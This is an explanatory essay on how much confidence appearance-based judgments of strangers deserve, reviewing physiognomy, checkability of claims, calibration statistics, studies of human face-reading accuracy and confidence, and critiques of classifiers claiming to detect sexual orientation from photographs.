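# How confidently AI systems should judge people from their appearance

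## What an appearance judgment is and when it cannot be checked

An appearance judgment is a claim about a person that rests only on how the person looks in an image or a video. People now ask AI systems to make these judgments. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, will accept a photograph of almost anybody. The person in the photograph, the target, usually doesn't know about the conversation. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) described research in which popular chatbots relied on facial features to decide whether someone was trustworthy, competent or likely to commit a crime. How much confidence such an answer deserves depends on the kind of claim and on whether anybody could find out that it was wrong.

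A user uploads an uncaptioned photograph of a young man in a dark jumper in front of a pale wall. The corners of his mouth are turned up. The user asks a chatbot six questions: Is he smiling? How old is he? Does he look honest? Is he honest? Is he gay? Is he ill? The chatbot can answer all six in the same tone, but the answers are four different kinds of claim.

### Four kinds of claim

"He is smiling" describes what is visible in a picture, so a user who doubts it can check by looking again. "He is happy" is an inference about how he feels, and the picture may not be enough to confirm it. In Chicago Booth's *Why reading faces is a dangerous game*, the psychologist Alexander Todorov gives the example of photographs of tennis players taken just after a point. The players' reactions are dramatic, but viewers can tell who won or lost the point only from their bodies, not from their faces.

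A model can only estimate the man's age, but he has a date of birth, so the estimate's error can be measured in years. NIST, the US standards institute, tested age-estimation software on a database of 6 million images in 2014. The best algorithm was off by 4.3 years on average and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. By February 2026, a new algorithm from the company ROC had brought the average error down to 2.5 years for South Asian women, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

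Height and weight, like age, can be checked. *Face-to-BMI* (2017), a paper on estimating body mass index from social media pictures, gives two reasons why personality is harder to judge, which are that the concept is vague and that its connection to facial features is weak. If a concept is vague, nobody can say what the right answer would be, whereas a weak connection means that a right answer exists but the face is a poor guide to it.

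"Does he look honest?" is a question about other people's impressions. The answer is yes if most people who saw the picture would think he looks honest, and a survey of raters would settle it. Raters tend to agree with each other. The University of Aberdeen's *Reading the face* shows computer-generated faces that people judge trustworthy, which have wide eyes, high eyebrows and round features, alongside faces that people distrust, which are angular with smaller eyes and lower brows. A model can get this kind of claim wrong, and researchers can measure by how much. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges*, reported that chatbots rank faces by attractiveness surprisingly well but score them higher than human judges do.

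An impression also depends on the photograph and the viewers. Another picture of the same man may give a different impression, and the University of Aberdeen notes that glasses would make him look more intelligent. Todorov's computer models of trustworthy-looking and competent-looking faces are based on ratings from mostly white American participants. So a careful answer to "does he look honest?" is something like "many people would find the man in this picture trustworthy", with some idea of which people.

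Saying whether he is honest, gay or ill, however, attributes a hidden trait to him. The trait is hidden because the truth about it lies in his conduct, his attractions or his body, and his face may or may not show any trace of it. Illness sometimes does show. Todorov cites a large study of twins, led from the University of Southern Denmark, in which looking young or old for one's age was the best predictor of how long a person would live, after age itself. He also cites a Swedish experiment in which participants rated people as less intelligent in photographs taken when they were short of sleep than in photographs taken when they were rested. Tired people do reason worse, so the impression has some warrant for that day, but it is easy to go further and unfairly conclude that the person is unintelligent.

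In English, "he looks honest to me" can be a report of an impression or a cautious claim that he is honest, so it is easy to slip from "looks honest" to "is honest." Todorov's essay for Chicago Booth describes the old art of face reading as this same confusion of impression with reality.

People with no training in AI draw the line in roughly the same place, though they care about more than the evidence. In *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), 3,745 non-experts judged what a company's software should infer from portraits. They rejected inferences of trustworthiness and likability for both advertising and hiring. They accepted inferences of skin colour and gender for advertising but not for hiring, even though the visual evidence is equally good in both cases. Ullstein (2024) put similar cases to people in several countries and found that opinions differed widely both within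 and between countries.

### Physiognomy and who believes in it

Physiognomy is the belief that facial features reveal character. It goes back to ancient Greece and China, and it became widely popular in Europe at the end of the eighteenth century through the *Essays on Physiognomy* of Johann Caspar Lavater, a Zurich clergyman. The captain of the *Beagle*, an admirer of Lavater, nearly turned Charles Darwin away because of his nose. A century after Lavater, the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso tried to show that criminals have recognisable faces, and eugenicists catalogued racial differences in appearance to rank some groups below others. When psychologists tested the supposed links properly in the twentieth century, many of them failed. *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (2019) notes that no stable and accepted physiognomic theory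 has emerged.

Many people still believe that faces reveal something about personality. In *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, Jaeger, Evans and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine a stranger's passport photo and rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with three statements, such as that a look at someone's face is enough to learn something about their personality. The share scoring above the midpoint was 52.1% in a representative sample of 2,624 Dutch adults, 47.6% in a British sample, 43.5% in a Nigerian sample and 55.2% in a group of Dutch students. Education and income made no detectable difference.

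The example statement is mild because it refers only to learning "something", and anyone whose average was above 4 counted as a believer. The Dutch average was 4.17, so many of these people lean towards the idea without being devoted to it. "Half of all people believe in physiognomy" would therefore overstate the result.

The survey's wording also matters because it asked people whether they themselves can read faces. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, someone might answer no and still think that an expert or an algorithm could extract the information, and that person would have good reason to upload a photograph to a chatbot. *How you look is who you are* (Madan, Savani and Johar, 2022) instead used statements about appearance and character in general. Across ten studies with 2,967 participants, those who believed more strongly that appearance reveals character were more confident in their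 own judgments of strangers and more supportive of facial profiling technology in law enforcement. According to Virginia Tech's *Face time* (2022), the researchers used questionnaires, but in some experiments they also led participants to believe that they were very good, or quite bad, at judging people from their looks.

### Three ways a claim can escape checking

To check a claim, one needs a criterion, a measure that people accept as the truth, such as a birth certificate for age or a laboratory result for an infection. Designers of psychological tests also need one. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that one common way to judge a new test is to see whether its scores correlate with related measures from outside the test, which psychologists call criterion validity. For a claim about a stranger in a photograph, the criterion can be missing in three ways.

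Sometimes there is no agreed criterion for checking a judgment. Suppose a user asks whether a man is a good person. His friends' opinions, his criminal record, his gifts to charity and a questionnaire could give conflicting answers. More facts about him would not settle the question, because people disagree about which facts count. Honesty presents nearly the same problem, since a man may be scrupulous with his employer's money and lie to his wife every week.

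In other cases, a known kind of evidence would settle the question, but nobody present can get it. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) deals with young people who reach the British border alone, ask for asylum and have no documents to show their age. The officers cannot check their dates of birth and have to judge by appearance, though a child may look like an adult or an adult like a child. Jha's *Classified Before Heard* (2026) explains that the Home Office currently treats a claimant as a child unless two officers independently conclude that appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone significantly over 18. The Home Office plans to add a software estimate at the border in 2027.

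Better evidence can come later, when a local authority takes up the case. Jha cites an official inspection of 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. It covered 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and whose age a local authority later assessed. The authorities found that 22 of them were children. This can't be taken as the error rate for the border as a whole, since the doubtful cases are probably the ones that get a second look. The local authorities' findings may also be wrong. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, describes age assessment as uncertain and often revised even without the software. Even so, 22 out of 29 is a bad result for judgments that policy reserves for very clear cases.

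Other appearance judgments could be checked, but nobody will check them. Suppose a user photographs a man sitting opposite on a train and asks a model whether he is ill. The user could ask the man, or a doctor could examine him. Instead, the user reads the answer and gets off at the next stop, and the man never hears the claim, which he could have corrected in one sentence if it was wrong. Such claims are easy to overlook because they seem testable. In practice, neither the user nor the model learns from a wrong answer, because neither gets any evidence of the error.

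The same question can fall into several of these situations. A barman holding the man's identity card can check his age at once, a border officer can't if the man has no papers, and the passenger on the train could ask but won't. Questions about character can become checkable when they are narrowed. There is no agreed criterion for whether he is honest, but there is one for whether he took the cash from the till on Tuesday, and a security camera may have recorded it. Researchers who count how often volunteers cheat in a game narrow the question in the same way, so they study something more limited than honesty. A fixed list of traits therefore cannot separate checkable judgments from uncheckable ones, because the difference also depends on who is asking and what else they can find out.

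A claim that nobody can check may still have good support. If a photograph showed a white-haired man with a deeply lined face, a model could fairly say that he is over fifty, even if no one in the conversation could confirm it. A laboratory could quickly establish his blood group, but his face gives no hint of it. OpenAI's category of "ungrounded inference" covers claims about a person that the supplied image or recording cannot support, whether or not anyone can check them.

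### Confidence held and confidence expressed

People's judgments can be measured separately from their confidence in them. Jaeger and colleagues showed 388 Dutch psychology students 20 photographs of people with neutral expressions. For each face, the students rated from 1 to 9 how trustworthy the person was, and then rated on the same scale how sure they were that their rating was accurate. A student who thought someone looked very trustworthy but wouldn't rely on that impression could give the face 8 for trustworthiness and 2 for confidence. Students who believed more in physiognomy were surer of their ratings and made slightly more extreme ones.

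The confidence a speaker expresses can also differ from the confidence they hold. Held confidence is how likely the speaker thinks a claim is to be true, and it shows in what they would bet. Expressed confidence is how likely their words make the claim sound to a listener. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a man is lying may say "he's obviously lying" for effect, while someone who is certain may say "I could be wrong" to be polite.

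The confidence a language model expresses can differ from the probabilities behind its answer. The model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and the user normally sees only the words that come out. If users asked a model "is he honest?" in a hundred separate conversations, it might answer yes 55 times and no 45 times, using the word "clearly" every time. Each user would read a confident verdict, though the model's answers are split almost evenly. Hedges such as "may" or "looks to me like" would lower the expressed confidence without changing that split. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out true, and checking it requires a criterion.

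### Correlation, base rate and pairwise accuracy

Research on faces reports its results mostly in a few figures that readers easily mistake for one another.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls exactly in step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise exactly in step). In the British sample of Jaeger and colleagues, trust in one's own intuition and belief in physiognomy correlated at r = 0.41. If r were 0, about 50 in 100 people in the upper half for trust in intuition would also be in the upper half for belief in physiognomy. At 0.41, with bell-shaped scores, about 63 in 100 would be. Among the 2,624 Dutch adults, belief in physiognomy correlated at 0.16 with the belief that personality has a biological basis, which corresponds to about 55 in 100. A correlation of 0.16 is very unlikely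 to arise by chance in a sample that large, but it barely helps in guessing what any one person thinks.

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait in question. If 2 in 100 passengers on a train have flu, a model that answers "not ill" to every photograph will be right 98 times in 100. In a doctor's waiting room where 60 in 100 have flu, the same model will be right only 40 times in 100. The percentage of correct answers therefore means little without the base rate.

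Pairwise accuracy, or AUC, is how often a classifier gives a higher score to a person with the trait than to a person without it. Guessing yields 50% and perfect ranking 100%. Suppose a classifier scores three ill people at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two healthy people at 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one ill and one healthy person, the ill person scores higher in five, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Halving every score would leave it at 83%, since only the order counts. This figure does not mean that a man whom the classifier flags has an 83% chance of being ill.

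Todorov and his co-authors ran a pairwise test of this kind, showing human judges pairs of unfamiliar US political candidates. From first impressions alone, the judges picked the election winner about 70% of the time. Each pair contained one winner, but a user with a single photograph has no such guarantee. The test also measured accuracy against votes, and voters see candidates' faces too. The result is therefore evidence that looking competent helps a candidate win, but it doesn't show whether the winners were more competent than the losers.

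## How accurate people are about strangers' faces

People form an impression of a stranger's character almost as soon as they see the face. Over and Cook (2026), in *Understanding the role of cultural learning in the emergence of first impressions*, review experiments in which volunteers saw a face for a tenth of a second or less and still gave reliable ratings of it. Different volunteers also tend to give similar ratings. Neither speed nor agreement makes an impression right, though together they can make it feel like something one has simply seen. For example, adults with round faces, large eyes and small chins strike people in many cultures as naive, but only a test of how these adults behave could show whether they really are easier to fool.

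### How far people agree, and why

Kenny, a psychologist who studies how people perceive one another, measures consensus by correlating two perceivers' ratings of the same targets. Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) measured both consensus and accuracy on the same photographs in *Testing perceivers’ accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces*. They showed 223 Dutch students pictures of 140 women from a German university, all with neutral expressions against a white background. The women had also filled in a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). Each student rated 20 of the women on all five traits. Consensus between individual students was low, ranging from 0.03 to 0.28 depending on the trait and the batch of photographs.

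Agreement looks much stronger when ratings are averaged. If any two raters correlate at 0.2, the averages of two separate groups of 25 raters will correlate at about 0.86, because the raters' individual quirks largely cancel out. So researchers can truthfully report that people agree on which faces look trustworthy, even though two friends looking at the same photographs would often disagree.

Averaging did not improve accuracy, though. About 32 students rated each woman, and the five correlations between their average ratings and the women's own answers ranged from −0.08 to 0.09. None was distinguishable from zero.

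People may flatter themselves on a questionnaire, so their answers are an imperfect measure of personality. W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter, recommends checking whether different people's judgments of personality agree and whether those judgments predict behaviour. Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues accept that ratings from people who knew the women would have been a better measure. They doubt that relying on questionnaires explains their result, because they found no accuracy even for traits such as extraversion, where people have less reason to flatter themselves. Earlier studies that used acquaintances' ratings found no stronger evidence for face reading.

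People could agree about faces without being right for at least two reasons. According to overgeneralisation theory, people are so attuned to expressions that they see a trace of a smile in a face whose mouth curves upwards at rest, and assume its owner is as warm as someone who is smiling. Over and Cook put more weight on culture. Children learn from storybooks, films and propaganda which features go with which characters, so people who grew up with the same stories share the same associations. Racist stereotypes, for example, are widely shared but have no basis in fact. Over and Cook argue that researchers have probably made first impressions look more accurate than they are by leaving people of colour out of their photographs.

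People rate the same person differently depending on the photograph. Since the person's character is the same in each photograph, the conflicting impressions can't all be right.

### What an accurate judgment requires

The psychologist David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, from 1995, breaks an accurate judgment into four steps. The target has to do something relevant to the trait (relevance), and do it where the judge can perceive it (availability). The judge then has to notice it (detection) and interpret it correctly (utilisation). *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), which uses the same steps to explain how people judge AI systems, assigns the first two to the target and the last two to the judge. All four are necessary, so if any step preserved none of the information, the judge would be guessing. If each step preserved 70%, about 24% would be left at the end.

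Extraversion does well on all four when the judge can watch the person act. An outgoing guest at a party talks a lot in front of everyone. The other guests will almost certainly notice, and most will correctly take it as a sign that she is sociable. Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, in *How accurate are your first impressions?*, give talkativeness as the cue that people seem to pick up in a short conversation. If the same woman is photographed against a white wall with a straight face, she is just as extraverted, but the photo doesn't show how much she talks, how loudly she speaks or how she gestures. The judge then has nothing to detect unless the shape of her face reflects her sociability.

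Honesty is hard to judge even with more to go on than a photograph. The relevant behaviour, such as what someone does with a wallet they find, happens when nobody is watching, and a dishonest person has good reason to act honestly when others are. Some theorists extend this argument to faces. If a facial feature did mark people as trustworthy, anyone who had it and cheated would profit from other people's trust, and the feature would soon stop being a reliable sign.

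Researchers have looked for such features regardless. The best-known candidate is the width of the face relative to its height, which early studies linked to aggression and untrustworthiness, supposedly because testosterone shapes both the face and the behaviour. Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues note in their review that many of the reported links disappeared in larger samples. In Funder's terms, nobody has shown that the cue is relevant. If it isn't, a judge who notices and relies on it will only make mistakes more consistently.

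### Tests of trustworthiness

The pooled evidence on trustworthiness is more favourable than this argument suggests. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) reports two meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies. One tested whether people who look more trustworthy are more trustworthy, and gave a correlation of 0.14 across faces. The other tested whether individual perceivers do better than chance, and gave 0.27. Both results were statistically significant, but Foo and colleagues concluded that such modest accuracy "is unlikely to be of practical utility". A correlation of 0.14 does give very little information about any one person.

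The pooled studies covered different kinds of conduct, and people judged aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness more accurately than honesty, criminality, agreeableness or whether someone would return money. A user who asks whether the man in a photograph is honest is therefore asking about one of the traits people judge less accurately. *Advances in Understanding the Detectability of Trustworthiness From the Face* calls for researchers to split "trustworthiness" into more precise parts.

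Many of the pooled results also weren't independent. According to Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, a third came from the same three sets of photographs. If one of those sets happened to include several honest people with honest-looking faces, every study that used it would contain the same coincidence.

Much of this research uses the trust game, in which one player decides whether to send money to another, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the money, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Jean-François Bonnefon, Wim De Neys and others showed photographs of trustees to new participants, who could tell the trustworthy ones from the untrustworthy ones about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, object that many of these studies used the same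 photographs, and some deliberately used the trustees whom earlier participants had judged most accurately, so the results aren't independent estimates of accuracy. They also object that the conditions under which people were accurate varied between studies. One team found accuracy only for men, in photographs that showed the hair, while another found more accuracy for women, and only after cropping the hair out.

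Jaeger, Oud and colleagues then ran their own trust games in Zurich with new photographs and real money. Thirty-one people had played as trustees. In each round the trustor could send 10 Swiss francs, which the experimenters tripled to 30, and the trustee had already decided how much of the 30 to return. Nine trustees never returned anything, and the average return was 6.78 francs, so trustors who sent the 10 francs lost money on average.

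In the first experiment, 131 students played as trustors and saw a photograph of each trustee before deciding whether to send money. For 75 of the students, the researchers had used software to shift each face 30% of the way towards a typical trustworthy-looking or untrustworthy-looking shape. The trustee was the same person either way, but the odds that a student would send money were 2.7 times higher for the trustworthy-looking version. People also act on such impressions in elections and perhaps in sentencing.

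The other 56 students saw the original faces, so only their choices could show how accurately people judge faces. They were no more likely to trust the trustees who returned more. Over 31 rounds they earned an average of 257 francs, while choosing at random had an expected return of 260. Keeping the money every time would have earned 310. The students would have done better to ignore the faces and learn the base rate, since trusting people in this group earned less on average than keeping the money.

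A trustor might send money out of politeness, so in the second experiment the researchers paid 266 students just to predict how much each trustee had returned. Of these, 174 saw cropped faces and 92 saw the full photographs with hair and earrings. Neither group's predictions had any detectable relation to what the trustees had done. The only hint of accuracy in the project was a very small link, in the first experiment, between the students' ratings of trustworthiness and the trustees' behaviour, and it did not reappear in the second.

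These results are strong evidence against the idea that a photograph gives people a useful advantage over a cheat. They are weaker evidence that the true correlation is zero, because hundreds of students judged only 31 faces. If the correlation across faces in general were 0.14, as in the meta-analysis, a random set of 31 would show a zero or negative correlation more than a fifth of the time.

### The case for a kernel of truth

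Some psychologists hold that first impressions contain a "kernel of truth", meaning they are slightly better than chance for some traits. The meta-analysis supports this view for trustworthiness. For intelligence, an earlier meta-analysis by Leslie Zebrowitz and colleagues put the average perceiver's accuracy at 0.19. For extraversion, one study of neutral faces found a correlation of 0.29 between impressions and personality scores, although others with similar methods found none.

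*Adults’ facial impressions of children’s niceness, but not shyness, show modest accuracy* found that adults could judge how nice a child was from a photograph with modest accuracy. The result is unusually persuasive because it held across different photographs of the same child, so it doesn't depend on one lucky picture. The same adults showed no accuracy in judging shyness, so the result doesn't extend to children's personalities in general.

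If people's faces do reveal a little about their character, one possible reason is that people come to behave the way others expect from their looks. In Slepian and Ames (2016), people's expectations of how others would see them, and their intentions to live up to those expectations, accounted for a link between how trustworthy they looked and how they behaved. A man whom everybody trusts may come to value being trusted, but as Over and Cook point out, he could equally learn that he can get away with behaving badly. If looks did shape character in this way, unrelated people who look almost identical should also have similar personalities, since strangers would treat them alike. Studies of such lookalikes have found little sign of this.

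Some of the positive findings are probably flukes. Many researchers tested all five personality traits, sometimes separately for men and women, without correcting for the number of tests. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, and journals are more likely to publish positive findings than null ones. This would explain why almost every study found a different set of traits visible in the face.

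Other studies made the task artificially easy. Researchers blended photographs of the people who scored highest on a trait into one face and those who scored lowest into another, then asked participants which was which. Every such study that Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues could identify found that people were accurate about agreeableness, and none found that they were accurate about openness. But the blends often came from only a few people, and showing them side by side draws attention to small differences that people wouldn't notice in a single stranger.

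Strangers' faces therefore plausibly reveal a little about a few traits. Sutherland and Young (2022), one of whom also worked on the meta-analysis of trustworthiness, say that impressions of traits from faces have limited accuracy at best and that their everyday use is problematic.

### Why a short video is better than a photograph

People judge strangers much more accurately when they can watch them behave. In *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, Carney, Colvin and Hall filmed mixed-sex pairs of students during a five-minute conversation. They then showed clips of 30 of these students, with sound, to 334 judges. The clips, or "thin slices" of behaviour, ran from five seconds to the full five minutes. The criterion for personality was the average of ratings by the students themselves, their friends and their parents, and the criterion for intelligence was a test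 score. The table gives the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the criterion.

| Quality judged | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Neuroticism | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Intelligence | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Openness | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The pattern fits Funder's model well. Earlier research had found that extraversion has more visible behavioural signs than any other Big Five trait, and here people judged it most accurately and their judgments of it improved most with time. They judged agreeableness least accurately. Almost anyone can be pleasant to a stranger for five minutes, so pleasantness in a first conversation doesn't distinguish people much.

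Accuracy depended on when a clip was taken as well as how long it was. Five-second clips from the first minute of conversation gave a correlation of only 0.02 for extraversion, while five-second clips from the third minute gave 0.42. Carney and colleagues suggest that people are awkward at first and become more like themselves as they relax. Each figure comes from only a few dozen judges, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between them is large.

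None of this shows that people can read faces, because the judges could also hear the targets talk. Even five seconds of speech can reveal a person's accent, vocabulary or nervous laugh. For a chatbot shown a still photograph, the relevant comparison is how accurate people are without sound or movement.

How accurately people judge strangers' faces depends on the photograph. In the research that Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues review, most studies that let the people photographed choose their expression, or that used their profile pictures, found some accuracy for extraversion, though one study of profile pictures found none for any of the Big Five traits. Over and Cook argue that researchers have routinely mixed facial behaviour, such as smiling or tilting the head, with stable features, such as the shape of the nose or the distance between the eyes. Everyday photographs also vary in make-up,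 jewellery and lighting.

Accuracy also depends on how the picture was chosen. Suppose a woman picks a profile photograph of herself laughing at a party, and strangers correctly guess that she is outgoing. They have learned this from her expression, her clothes, the setting and her decision to be seen that way. Her passport photograph would give them almost none of this information. People can therefore judge strangers accurately from profile pictures even if they can't judge them accurately from the face itself.

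These cues can mislead as easily as they inform. The man in the dark jumper may be smiling because the photographer told him to. His friends might know that he hates parties, but a stranger can't tell from one picture whether he smiles often or was just doing as he was asked.

### Emotion is a separate question

A photograph could in principle show what someone felt when it was taken, even if it shows nothing of their character, because a face can change with a passing emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how people express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, between situations and even between people in the same situation. Similar facial movements can also express more than one emotion.

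Angry people often don't scowl, so a calm face is poor evidence that someone is calm. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating or facing the sun, so a scowl is poor evidence of anger. The second problem is more serious for a viewer with a single photograph, who sees the expression without the situation that produced it. The tennis players mentioned earlier, whose faces didn't show whether they had won or lost the point, are an example.

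In the thin-slice study, Carney and colleagues compared judges' ratings of emotion with those of trained coders, who watched the same conversations and noted, for instance, how often each person laughed or showed signs of tension. Judges reached 0.31 for negative emotion after five seconds, the highest figure for any quality at that length. For positive emotion they were no better than chance at five seconds and reached 0.28 at twenty. These results look more encouraging, but they show only that the judges agreed with more careful viewers about how the targets behaved. Both would have judged a miserable target who hid it well to be cheerful.

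### Whether people know when they are right

Someone who usually misjudges strangers could still be useful if they knew which of their judgments to trust. A person who can read only one stranger in ten would be worth listening to if they stayed silent about the other nine. Knowing which of one's judgments to trust is called meta-accuracy, and it matters here because stated confidence is informative only if confident judgments are more likely to be right.

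Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues tested whether people's confidence in their judgments tracks their accuracy. In the experiment with the 140 women, the students rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 9, and the average was 6.3. The researchers offered a €50 voucher to the student with the most accurate ratings and another to the student whose confidence best tracked their accuracy. Ratings that students felt sure about were no closer to the women's own descriptions than the rest, and the more confident students were no more accurate than the less confident ones.

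In a second, easier experiment, the researchers showed 423 Americans pairs of faces and asked which person was more extraverted. Participants judged 90 pairs each and chose the right person 51.1% of the time. That only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a Bayesian analysis favoured pure guessing by 28 to 1. Participants were no more accurate on pairs who differed greatly in extraversion than on pairs who barely differed, which would be surprising if extraversion showed in the face.

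Participants could also bet ten coins on each answer, doubling them if they were right and losing them if they were wrong. They bet on 56% of the pairs, and the answers they bet on were no more accurate than the others. Those who varied their bets finished with slightly more coins than chance would predict, 912.6 against 900, but they didn't need to know which of their answers were more likely to be right to do this. Someone who answers 51.1% of pairs correctly and bets on a random half or so of them should finish with about 911.

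At the end, participants estimated how many pairs they had judged correctly. Although the researchers reminded them that guessing would get about half right, the average estimate was 63%, and 84% of participants overestimated their score. The trust games in Zurich gave a similar result, with students no more accurate when they reported high confidence.

*The Accuracy and Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions from Faces* (Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the study, gives a total of 1,660 faces in its summary. The published version describes 280 different people, whom the researchers combined into 1,260 pairs. The preprint also includes an extra result from the first experiment: the surer students felt, the further their ratings were from the women's own scores. This is probably because people use the ends of the scale when they feel sure, and an extreme guess usually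 misses by more than a cautious one when neither is based on any information.

In 2010, Daniel Ames and colleagues tested meta-accuracy, people's sense of how accurate their judgments are, in three smaller studies. In the one with photographs, 25 people judged 21 targets, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The other two used one-minute videos of mock interviews. People in those studies showed a little insight into their own accuracy, though the evidence was clear in one and doubtful in the other. According to a summary by Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, moderately confident judgments were more accurate than unconfident ones, so people had reason to take note when they felt they had no idea.

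The most favourable result comes from *Do We Know When Our Impressions of Others Are Valid?* (Biesanz, Human and colleagues, 2011), in which two groups of strangers met in person. According to ScienceBlog's *People know when first impressions are accurate*, each group had more than 100 people, and everyone talked to everyone else for three minutes. After each chat, participants rated the other person's personality and said how well they thought their impression would match that of someone who knew the person very well. The researchers compared the ratings with reports from the targets themselves, their parents and their peers. When participants thought their impression of someone was accurate, it generally was. The abstract quoted in *You Know When Your First Impressions Are Accurate* says this held for all but the very highest levels of confidence.

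The difference may arise partly because people who are guessing about every photograph have no better or worse judgments to tell apart, so their confidence can't track their accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the first experiment judged some of the women more accurately than others but were not clearly more confident about those women. The evidence about their confidence was weak, though.

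People can also tell from a conversation how much they have learned about their partner. Someone whose partner talked freely about her family for three minutes knows he has more to go on than if she had given one-word answers and kept looking at the door. Neutral portraits all show about the same amount, so viewers' confidence has to come from something else, such as how strongly a face resembles a type. The studies by Ames and colleagues fit this account, since they found no insight with photographs and a little with videos.

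Biesanz and colleagues also measured two kinds of accuracy. Participants who felt confident saw more of what set the other person apart, and also saw the person as closer to what people are generally like. Someone could achieve the second kind without special insight into the individual, by assuming that a pleasant stranger is much like everybody else. A direct test would have the same people judge the same targets from a portrait, a silent video and a conversation, with one criterion throughout.

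People who were generally confident about their first impressions were no more accurate than people who were generally doubtful, whether they had talked to the stranger for three minutes or only seen a photograph.

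## What face-reading algorithms have shown

The poor results of human judges may mean only that people miss information a photograph contains. A machine-learning classifier can compare thousands of faces and pick up differences too small or too scattered for anyone to notice. Since 2016, several research teams have reported classifiers that separate gay from straight people, criminals from other people, or liberals from conservatives much better than chance.

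Each of these results raises three questions. The first is whether the algorithm found a pattern that would also appear in new photographs. The second is whether that pattern is in the face, since it could equally come from make-up, the camera angle or the file format. The third is whether the algorithm measures the trait named in the study, because a score called "conscientiousness" might mostly reflect how well groomed someone is.

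### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

The best-known study is Kosinski and Wang's 2018 paper *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*. They took 35,326 photographs from a dating website, where users' profiles showed whether they were looking for men or women. An existing face-recognition network turned each face into a long list of numbers. Kosinski and Wang then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of those numbers that best separated gay users from straight ones.

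Given one gay man and one straight man, the classifier gave the gay man the higher score 81% of the time. Its pairwise accuracy for women was 71%. Inverse reported that with five photographs of each person, pairwise accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women, while human judges' pairwise accuracy was 61% for men and 54% for women.

The comparison with people was uneven because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled photographs from the same website, whereas the human judges had only their existing beliefs about how gay people look. Part of the classifier's advantage may have come from patterns in how that site's users present themselves.

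Kosinski and Wang also proposed a biological explanation based on the prenatal hormone theory, according to which unusual hormone levels in the womb affect both a person's later attractions and the shape of their face. They reported that the gay men in their sample had more feminine faces than the straight men, and the lesbians more masculine faces than the straight women. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) point out in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* that Kosinski and Wang called this "strong support" for the theory in the preprint, but said only that the results were consistent with it in the published version.

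Andrews and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call the reasoning circular, because Kosinski and Wang measured femininity with a separate model trained on gender, which could have found no difference. But that model identified the gay person in only 57% of pairs of men and 58% of pairs of women, so femininity explains little of the main result. Their stronger objection is that a classifier's accuracy can't show what caused the pattern it found. Andrews and colleagues also cite twin research from the 1990s in which 52% of gay men's identical twin brothers were gay too. Identical twins have nearly the same facial structure, so a classifier that used only structure would give both brothers nearly the same score. In that sample, it would be wrong about one brother in almost half of the pairs.

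Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell looked for a simpler explanation of the classifier's accuracy in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* (2018). They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their orientation and habits such as wearing make-up or glasses. They then considered pairs of women, one straight and one lesbian. If only one of the two wore eyeshadow, they guessed that she was straight, and otherwise they guessed at random. This method was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, about things such as lipstick, long hair and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70%, almost equal to the classifier's 71%.

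They also argued that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger, and straight women from slightly above. A classifier could register this difference in angle as a difference in bone structure. The survey shows that a classifier could achieve a result like the one for women without any hidden signal in the face. It doesn't prove that the original classifier used any of these cues, and its calculation for women can't account for the higher figure for men.

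Andrew Gelman, Greggor Mattson and Daniel Simpson argued more broadly in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (2018) that recognising someone as gay is a social matter from the start, so researchers can't remove the social setting and expect to find a purely biological signal. For example, people choose their dating profile pictures to attract a particular kind of partner.

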